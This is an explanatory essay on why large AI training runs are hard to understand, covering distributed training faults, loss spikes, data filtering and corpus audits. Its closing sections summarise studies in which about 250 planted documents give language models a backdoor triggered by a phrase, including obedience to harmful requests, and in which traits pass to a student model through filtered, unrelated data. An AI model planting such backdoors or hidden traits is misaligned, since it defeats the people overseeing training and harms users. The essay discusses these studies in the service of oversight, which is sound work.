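# Why large AI training runs are hard for people to understand, and what interpretability and auditing can recover

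## What a training run is and what understanding one would require

A training run is one pass through the process that turns a starting set of numbers into an AI model. Computers feed the model data, measure how far its output is from what the data or a scoring rule specifies, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat until the developers stop and save the result. Runs like this produce all the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, including their faults. Developers, regulators and outside auditors therefore want to know what happened in a run and why it produced the model it did.

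Nobody knows all of this for the biggest runs, including the people who carried them out. This is partly because there is too much to read, and partly because nobody writes down a model's behaviour in advance. In *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, says that developers can't design specific behaviours the way they can in traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

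### One step of learning

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. The formula contains adjustable numbers, which researchers call parameters or weights. Their values hold whatever the model has learned.

Take a toy model with a single parameter *w*, which predicts a number by multiplying its input by *w*. One training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2. The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, a common choice, it comes to (6 − 2)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as *w* changes, here −16, which means that raising *w* lowers the loss. A gradient step then moves the parameter a little way downhill:

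new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × gradient)

The developers choose the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05, one step changes *w* from 1 to 1.8, the prediction from 2 to 3.6 and the loss from 16 to 5.76. More steps on the same example bring *w* close to 3.

Training a language model involves the same step with billions of parameters at once. The example is a stretch of text, the correct answer is the token that comes next, and the loss is high when the model assigned that token a low probability. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model assigned "mat" a probability of 0.1, the usual loss is about 2.3, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5.

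*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) points out that the gradient for any one parameter depends on the current values of all the others. A training example's effect on the model therefore depends on when it appears in training and on the changes made by every earlier step.

### A run from corpus to finished model

Frontier companies publish little about their training runs, and the fullest accounts come from open projects. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for each stage of training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.

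The team first gathered web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text, and removed duplicates. From a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, they drew a mix of 5.9 trillion, with some of the better text repeated. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learned to predict this text. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. Each gradient step used about 8 million tokens, so the stage took a little under 700,000 steps. Two short stages on more selective data followed. The first used 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering. The team made two runs of this stage in parallel and merged the results into one model. The second used long documents so that the model could handle longer inputs.

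At this point, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, the name for all the later stages, teaches it to do so. The Olmo team began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They tried four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, then spent half a day evaluating and merging. Next they trained the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and they finished with reinforcement learning.

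In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of copying text, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts. An environment is the setting for a task, with its instructions, tools and scoring. (Some people use the word only for the setting and call the instructions and scoring the "task".) One of their examples is a software repository with a bug. An episode is one attempt, in which the model reads files, edits the code and stops. The grader is the program or model that scores the attempt. Here it runs the repository's tests and checks whether they pass. A transcript is the written record of the episode.

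Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the bug and 3 of them pass. The gradient steps that follow make the choices in those 3 more likely. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The calculation uses the score and has no term for whether the bug is really gone.

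Throughout the run, the team saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters at one moment, and tested them to decide which to carry forward. The RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability, and the whole sequence took about 56 days. The team then continued the best RL run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

As far as outsiders can tell, a frontier run follows the same outline on a far larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The stages can also repeat, with the model from an earlier stage producing some of the data for a later one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model: fine-tuning, RL, a second round of fine-tuning on the RL model's best outputs, then RL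 again.

### Data, procedure, history, model

Ettinger and colleagues list their data, code, training logs and models separately on the front page. This division is useful for any run because an overseer could have one of these without the others.

The data is everything the model learned from: the corpus, the example answers, the preference pairs, and the RL tasks. The procedure is the code and settings, including the filters that selected the data and the graders that scored the episodes. The resulting model is the final set of parameters, which anyone who has it can run and query.

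The history is what actually happened, and people often confuse it with the procedure. The two differ even in careful projects, and a clean copy of the final recipe would not show the changes made along the way. Olmo's team planned the larger model's learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but cut it short at 5.5 trillion. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, includes a table of which training stages count as ancestors of the released model. Its developers discarded one stretch of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error and rebuilt the curriculum. Later they began a second pass from a checkpoint partway through the first, because the checkpoints after it looked worse on an internal measure.

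Keeping a full history of a training run takes some effort. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models built for studying training, provides 386 complete training states and the order of the data, so anyone can regenerate the text used at any step. Even so, the states were saved only once every 20 billion tokens, and anyone who wants to know how the parameters changed in between has to resume from a saved state and rerun the training.

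### Knowing what was done and knowing why it gave this model

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, defines full openness as a release from which people can retrace every stage. Someone who did this would know which data went in, in which order, and under which settings. To understand why the run produced this model, they would also need to know how changing some piece of the data or procedure would have changed the result, and what inside the model produces the behaviour in question.

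In ordinary software, having the first kind of knowledge gives you most of the second. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) uses noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a simple example. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. If a programmer codes those rules and the program makes an odd move, they can find the rule that produced it and change that line.

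Now suppose the same programmer trains a network to tell cats from dogs. The programmer wrote all of the code, which is fewer than 100 lines, and has the photographs, every log and every weight. One day the network labels a particular dog "cat". The programmer can't look up a rule about ears or snouts, because no one wrote one. The network learned to tell the animals apart from the photographs, through many small changes to its weights. The programmer can describe everything that was done in training and still be unable to explain why the network mislabeled this dog. Lillicrap and Kording write that people in their field understand the training code and teach it to students, but that nobody they know feels they understand how the trained network works.

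Koh and Liang's 2017 experiments on image classifiers, which Stein and Raidl discuss, show that inspecting training data, even all of it, may not reveal how it will affect the model. A change to a single training image, too slight for the eye to notice, flipped the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. A reviewer comparing the two training sets by eye would have seen no difference. The change was adversarial, and the result is not evidence that every stray document has this much influence on a language model.

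Stein and Raidl call the general problem "learning opacity" and argue that access doesn't remove it. A researcher with the algorithm, settings, data and source code has a complete description of the learning process, but often still can't predict even its rough course. In work they cite, changing one parameter of the distribution used to draw the starting weights determined whether training settled down. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible.

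That conclusion seems a bit too strong for oversight. Much of Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns whether an expert can predict how a run will go. An overseer usually arrives after the run, with a finished model and perhaps some records, and asks about one behaviour. Meteorologists who can't forecast a storm a month ahead can still explain much of it afterwards. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

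Still, in practice, people have mostly settled for the lower standard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a demanding standard for what staff at an AI company should be able to explain about their own work. It requires a thorough grasp of design, implementation and process, but for the root causes of model behaviour it requires only as much understanding as the industry generally has, which at present isn't much.

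### What goes out of reach, and for which reason

A team can store and search a training corpus of several trillion words and open any document in it, but no person can read more than a tiny fraction of it.

Scale, meaning the number of parameters, steps and chips, mostly makes the training history and the resulting model harder to understand. Olmo's pretraining had close to 700,000 steps, each of which could change the model's 32 billion parameters, and the parameters of the finished model have no labels. Scale also rules out the most direct way to answer a "why" question, which is to change one thing and train again. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 56 days at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. Spending that again would answer only one question, about a model much smaller than those at the frontier.

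The number of variants makes the procedure hard to understand. A variant is a version of a model or recipe that differs from others in data, settings, code or random seed, and developers arrive at the recipe for a big run by trying a great many variants and discarding most of them. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the large one, so the reasons for a given setting are found in other runs. Some of those reasons involve models built by other people. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces Olmo 3 Instruct, a sibling model tuned for short, direct answers, back to 409 upstream artifacts, up to eight layers deep. A reader could have all the code for the final run and still not know why it was set up that way, or which of its differences from the discarded versions mattered.

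Because of speed, people lose track of a run's procedure as well as its history as it unfolds. The procedure, meaning the code and settings, is the only part of a run short enough for a person to read. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording could assume that people understood it, but that depends on somebody reading it. AI agents now write code and run experiments inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who expect the volume to overwhelm human review long before the work becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

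## How size and distributed hardware hide what happens during a run

A gradient step on a large model is the same operation as the toy step with *w*, but it uses millions of tokens and runs across thousands of chips. People watching the run see a handful of averages from each step, and most of the other details are lost before the next step starts.

### One step on thousands of chips

Marin, an open project at Stanford, aims to share the whole path to a model, including code, data, experiments, settings and training logs (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). The usual batch in its 32-billion-parameter run was 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 34 million tokens per step, according to Marin's retrospective.

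In a simplified training step, the software divides a batch of sequences among groups of chips. Each group has a full copy of the model, spread over its chips because one chip's memory is too small. The group runs its sequences through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get a gradient. The groups then exchange gradients over the network and average them. Every group applies the same averaged gradient, so all the copies match again before the next batch. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips, points out that this constant exchange is why a fault in one machine can disturb the whole run.

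Averaging also destroys information. Suppose two chips train the toy model, both with *w* = 1 and the input 2. On the first chip, the correct answer is 6, so the gradient is −16. On the second, the correct answer is 2, which the model already gives, so the gradient is 0. The average is −8. If the correct answer were 4 on both chips, each gradient would be −8, and so would the average. The update to *w* is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the average can't tell which examples produced it.

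Storing a separate gradient for each sequence isn't practical. One gradient for 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so gradients for all 8,192 sequences would take about 524 terabytes for one of the run's 192,000 steps. The software normally doesn't compute them separately, because each chip adds up the contributions of its sequences as it goes.

Teams log the average loss, the overall size of the gradient, the learning rate and the throughput (tokens the cluster processes per second). They also periodically measure the loss on held-out text and run benchmarks. The logs don't normally show how each document changed the parameters, or whether a faulty chip produced wrong results.

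### What an average loss can't show

If the loss on a fraction *f* of the data changes by *d*, the mean loss changes by *f* × *d*. When *f* = 0.00001 and *d* = 2, which is a very large change for those documents, the mean changes by 0.00002.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss varies from sequence to sequence with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean loss of a batch of 8,192 sequences then has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√8,192, or 0.0055, which is more than 270 times the shift. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise, but reducing it to the size of the shift, 0.00002, would take about 76,000 batches. That is 40% of Marin's run, and the loss changes for many other reasons over that many batches.

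Marin trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, so even 0.00001 of its data is 64 million tokens, or about 500 novels.

Splitting the loss by data source helps. If all the affected documents come from a source that makes up 0.1% of the data, they are 1% of that source, and the source's average loss moves by 0.02. But this only works if someone picked the right grouping in advance.

In Marin's run, the team found bad data by another route, a test late in training on GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest model they compared it with, because test questions had leaked into the training data. Leaked questions would normally raise a score, but these copies lacked some formatting tags that the standard test uses, and the model seems to have done worse when the tags appeared. The team had already changed its code to leave out the file containing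 the questions, but training used a cached copy of the old dataset that was still on the cluster, so anyone who checked only the code would have thought the data was clean.

Sometimes the loss curve does show that something has happened, without showing what. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't move. That pattern usually means that the data mix has changed, and the team hadn't changed it. They already suspected the shuffle. To save memory, the software computed the position of each training item with a formula:

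position = (*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *N*

Here *x* counts up from 0 and *N* is the size of the dataset. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. The formula guarantees only that every item appears once. If *a* is small and *N* is huge, a batch consists of items that are close together in the same files, and the model can train on one kind of text for a long stretch. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and both problems went away.

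### Machines that crash

When a training run uses enough chips, hardware failures are routine. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, describes the best-known case, Meta's training of Llama 3, which the company reported in 2024. The run used 16,384 GPUs, the type of chip most developers train on, and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of these interruptions.

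*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. Much smaller clusters are interrupted less often. The training run described in *LLM360 K2* (2025), for an open 65-billion-parameter model, used 480 GPUs and had hardware problems almost every week. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one failed GPU meant restarting the whole job from the latest checkpoint.

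Interruptions like these do little harm to understanding of a run, because everybody notices a crash and the job resumes from a checkpoint. The 32,000-GPU job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

AI is now also good at diagnosing crashes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, and isolated a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic says such work would normally take. However, the company chose the example, and a crash is a relatively easy fault to investigate because each test clearly shows whether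 the job still crashes.

### Machines that get the sums wrong

A chip can also return a wrong number and keep working, which engineers call silent data corruption. On the 32,000-GPU job, staff attributed 37 interruptions to such errors and traced them to seven machines. Finding the root cause took several hours to several days, and in some cases the first sign of trouble was a model evaluation. *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate that such an event happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Training pushes chips so hard that it can expose defects that factory tests missed.

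In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of what these errors do. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for silent corruption, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Their software forced every calculation into a fixed order so that healthy machines produced identical results, which meant any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

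Most of the errors were small. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. In pretraining, the loss curves of all 15 faulty machines looked the same as the healthy machine's, but the parameters of their models drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly. Models drifted at similar rates whether their machines made errors often or very rarely, which suggests that an error only has to push training onto a different path and that ordinary training then widens the gap.

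This usually has little effect on test scores. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been reshuffled. But on one task, one faulty machine's loss spiked near the end of training and its model scored zero, though the same machine did fine on other tasks.

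The experiment probably overstates the problem in one respect, because a faulty machine did all the work for its model, whereas in a real run it would be one of thousands. But a real run is much longer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also weak evidence of whether a model's other behaviour changed.

These errors are hard to catch. Ma and colleagues found checksums, a standard way of verifying arithmetic, unreliable for this purpose. Their measurements also interfered with the errors they were trying to observe. Comparing results more often slowed the chips down, and one machine that otherwise produced errors at every step then made very few.

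They suggest having spare machines recompute part of each step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a version that needs less computation, recomputing only the latest step, and only when an update looks suspicious. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults do lasting damage mainly in the part of the forward calculation that works out which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. Protecting the vulnerable parts increased running time by between 1.65% and 6.76%. Both groups worked with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the overhead and reliability at frontier scale are still unknown.

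Healthy hardware can also give different results for the same sum, because computers round after each addition and the order of the numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. In a large cluster, the order can depend on which chip finishes first. If tiny hardware errors can change the course of training, rounding differences presumably can too. Resuming from an old checkpoint to see what happened next will reproduce the original steps only if the software fixes the order of every calculation, as Ma and colleagues' did.

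Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to generate the model's attempts quickly and another to compute the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The usual update rule assumes that these probabilities match. If the second program's probability were 0.1% lower for every token, its probability for a 1,000-token attempt would be 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, times the first program's. In practice the differences go both ways and partly cancel, but the update can still be slightly wrong even when the grader is perfect, and the average reward doesn't show the error. Teams can correct for it if they save the first program's probabilities along with each attempt.

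### Loss spikes at Marin

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. The loss may recover within a few steps, or the spike may ruin the model. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more spikes than its earlier 8-billion-parameter run. The team publicly asked other developers about the spikes, and the replies ranged from "acceptable" to "doomed".

They first lowered the limit on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. According to Marin's public log, they then noticed that a spike in the size of the parameter update always came before a spike in the loss, so they added a filter to cap unusually large updates and another setting to skip them. These measures may have softened the spikes but didn't stop them, and by step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer failed too.

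The team finally stopped the spikes by changing the model itself. They added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers the model uses to calculate how relevant tokens are to each other. The loss rose briefly after the change but recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

This episode is unusually well documented, but its cause is still partly uncertain. The team concluded that the problem lay in that part of the network. But they had also tried a 70-billion-parameter run without QK-Norm, and it was stable. They note that Meta seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have been enough.

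The team also says they accidentally switched off the update filter for a few thousand steps around the time the spikes got worse, which may have contributed. A graph of the loss doesn't record changes like this. In *Interactive Training 2*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does. People, scripts and AI agents send all their changes to a live run through one interface, which logs who requested each change, when it took effect and whether it worked. It would have recorded the filter being switched off if that change had gone through the interface. So far they have demonstrated the system on five small training jobs.

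### Whether size is the main problem

All these faults become more common with more chips, so it's natural to think of size as the main obstacle. I​n one way, though, large runs are very predictable. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their final losses, and extend the curve to the big run. A common form is

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*b*

where *C* is the amount of computation and the small runs determine *E*, *A* and *b*. Marin's Delphi models are a recent example. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance predicted the final loss of the largest one, with 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%. It used 300 times less computation than the run itself.

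That forecast is impressive, but it predicts an average. On a loss of 2, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, or 200 times the shift that those 500 novels' worth of text would produce.

The loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes one model more capable than another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and points out that they don't depend on reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's report on the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

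Forecasts also depend on the training recipe staying the same. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the equivalent losses for the company's models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast extrapolated from the earlier models would have missed this acceleration.

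Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. At Anthropic, at least, more computation isn't the main reason for recent progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心, which cites a post by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification from McCandlish.

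Runs below that threshold can still be very large. Pretraining operations are commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 10^24 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At the per-chip speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, 10^26 operations would take 38,000 chips about 100 days. A run of that size would have all the hardware problems described above.

Size makes it much harder to find out what happened in a run, but it seems to be less of an obstacle to explaining why the model came out as it did. Lillicrap and Kording's network for telling cats from dogs is tiny, but its programmer still can't explain its mistakes. If better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, someone comparing a new model with the last one mostly needs to know what changed in the recipe and what each change did, which they couldn't learn just by using a smaller cluster.

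## Why trillions of words of training data cannot be read

Data is by far the largest part of any training recipe, and the amount has grown quickly. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023. A year later, it trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a large Chinese model. NVIDIA describes a corpus of 25 trillion tokens in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used 28.5 trillion for the model in *GLM-5* (2026). DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion for its V4 models and trained the larger one on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The companies with the strongest closed models generally don't publish their totals.

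These counts are only roughly comparable because developers cut text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a Korean model, reports 12.5 trillion tokens but calculates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes it compares.

Storing this much text is easy. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) assumes four bytes per token, which puts Olmo 3's pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens would take up 120 terabytes and fit on a small stack of hard drives.

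Reading it is another matter. Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, a full-time job:

30 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 22.5 trillion words

250 words × 60 minutes × 2,000 hours = 30 million words a year

22.5 trillion ÷ 30 million = 750,000 person-years

A thousand full-time readers would need 750 years to read the text, and that assumes a generous reading speed for a corpus full of computer code and regulations. The corpus holds about 64,000 times as many words as the average college-aged person has met in their life, which is about 350 million according to an estimate cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

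### How programs choose the text

Nobody can read the whole corpus, so programs select what goes into it. People write those programs and check some of the results, but each step involves billions of small decisions that no one reviews.

The first step is to extract the text. A web page contains code, menus, adverts and some writing, and software tries to keep only the writing. Scanned books and PDFs are harder to extract text from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the developers accepted one source, then dropped it after reading samples and finding that its numbers and English words had turned into placeholders. The dataset had only about 39 billion distinct tokens, and the fault seems to have run through that whole source, so a few samples were enough to show it. A fault that affected only one website's pages would be much harder to find.

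Next, software removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but much of the web is near-copies, such as the same news agency story under different headlines. A common method breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two documents share. If they have 100 different runs between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8, and the software drops one if the threshold is 0.8 or lower. Ten billion documents make about 5 × 10^19 pairs, far too many to compare, so the software first computes short fingerprints that tend to match when documents overlap, then compares only the documents whose fingerprints match. For SlimPajama, an open corpus, this step and some quality filtering cut 1.21 trillion tokens to 627 billion, according to *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026). Checking those decisions would require looking at the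 583 billion discarded tokens as well as the ones that remained.

A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples to recognize good text, then scores what is left. GLM-5's developers trained one on Wikipedia entries and text labelled by a language model, and used it to recover pages with useful knowledge from the mediocre part of the web. DeepSeek filtered out pages that looked auto-generated or built from a template. Developers also choose a cut-off score, which they may change during a run. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens, filtering the same corpus again with a much higher cut-off, and then training on the result for another trillion tokens.

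As with the network that tells cats from dogs, nobody can look up why a classifier rejected a particular page. So explaining what is in a large model's training data partly requires understanding a smaller model that nobody fully understands either.

Mixing determines how much of each source the model sees. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on NVIDIA's largest model of that family, divides its data into 19 categories. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38% of the last 5 trillion. Motif 3's developers adjusted the proportions continuously, step by step. The size of a source is therefore a poor guide to its influence. If a source has 10 billion tokens and makes up 1% of a 20-trillion-token run, the model trains on it 20 times.

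Developers also have other models write or rewrite some of the text. Arcee's largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion of those 20 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models to summarise 5.4 million court cases and to write out reasoning for questions about moral scenarios. To trace a sentence in such data, an auditor has to find the original page, the instructions for rewriting it, and the exact model that rewrote it, which had its own training run.

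Developers do test these choices. NVIDIA took a smaller, partly trained model and continued its training on 100 billion tokens that included the new legal datasets. The model's average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. This is good evidence that legal data helps with legal tasks, but it doesn't show whether the same data changed how the model behaves elsewhere, or whether a model many times larger would respond the same way.

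### What audits of public corpora have found

Outsiders have audited some of the open corpora and keep finding things the builders didn't report, according to a review of this work in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). In an early audit, in 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned-up web crawl from Google that has been used to train many language models. They found unexpected sources, test questions from benchmarks, and evidence that the filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. A year later, Kreutzer and colleagues found poor-quality text and mislabelled languages in multilingual web corpora. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) summarises both audits.

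LAION-5B, an open index of more than five billion captioned web images, had been public for over a year when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2023 that it included links to child sexual abuse material. The researchers relied heavily on matching images against records of known abuse material. This kind of search can cover an entire dataset, but someone has to know what to look for.

The Wieszcz-XIX team audited their corpus before training on it, so the text they released is the same text they trained the models on. This seems clearly better than leaving the audit to others afterwards. The corpus is 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, which is tiny by current standards, but one person would still need about 100 years to read it.

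Most corpora aren't open to audits at all. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for what developers disclose about pretraining. All the releases had downloadable weights, so the sample leaves out the closed frontier models. The size of the data was given for 37 releases. Only three releases had an adequate breakdown by subject area, only two had one by language, and none gave enough information about the overlap between training data and tests. The criteria are strict, and a developer can miss one while still publishing useful detail. For instance, all 14 fully open releases provided enough to replicate the data, so an outsider could work out the language breakdown.

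Disclosure isn't steadily improving. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases within model families, and the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta listed the data sources for the first Llama model and the proportion of each, but hasn't published an equivalent list for the later versions in the study's sample.

### What a sample can show

A reasonable objection is that an overseer shouldn't need to read every document to know what a corpus contains, just as pollsters don't interview every voter.

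Reading a random sample is enough to measure common content. Suppose legal text makes up 10% of the documents. Reading 1,000 random documents will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of that share, whether the corpus has a million documents or 30 billion. At 750 words per document, that takes about 50 hours. An overseer can learn the mix of subjects, the amount of spam or the share of machine-translated text this way, and audits have found several serious problems of that kind.

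Random sampling is a poor way to find rare content. If a fraction *p* of the documents is harmful, the chance of reading *n* random documents and finding no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so a reviewer who reads *n* documents and finds nothing can only conclude that harmful ones are probably rarer than 3 in *n*. Reading 100,000 documents would take one person two and a half years, and even if all of them were clean, a corpus of 30 billion documents (roughly 30 trillion tokens) could still contain 900,000 harmful ones.

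How much it matters that people can't read all the training data depends on how few documents can change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiment on this to date. They tested how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

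Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, and the number grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of planted documents fixed at 100, 250 or 500. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more ordinary text.

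With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' data. The same pattern held when existing models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the ordinary data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

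The largest corpus in the experiment was less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and earlier studies are inconclusive on this. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on ordinary text slowly weakened it. A quality filter would probably catch many documents full of gibberish, and behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish may need more examples.

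Still, the experiment removes the main reason to think that dilution protects a large corpus. A team would have to read about 360 million documents, which would take 9,000 person-years, to be 95% sure of coming across one of 250 among 30 billion. Searching the whole corpus for the trigger would take very little time, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

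Subliminal learning poses a different problem from finding the right document, because researchers can examine every document and still find nothing wrong.

Cloud and colleagues, who published the original study in *Nature* in 2026, gave one model (the teacher) a trait such as a preference for owls, usually by instructing it to have one. They had it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a second model (the student) on the filtered output and asked it for its favourite animal. The student often picked the teacher's favourite. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an especially strong case with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The model chose "cat" 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. When trained instead on numbers from a teacher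 with no such preference, it chose "cat" 2.9% of the time.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and lists of chess moves. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference. Chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly.

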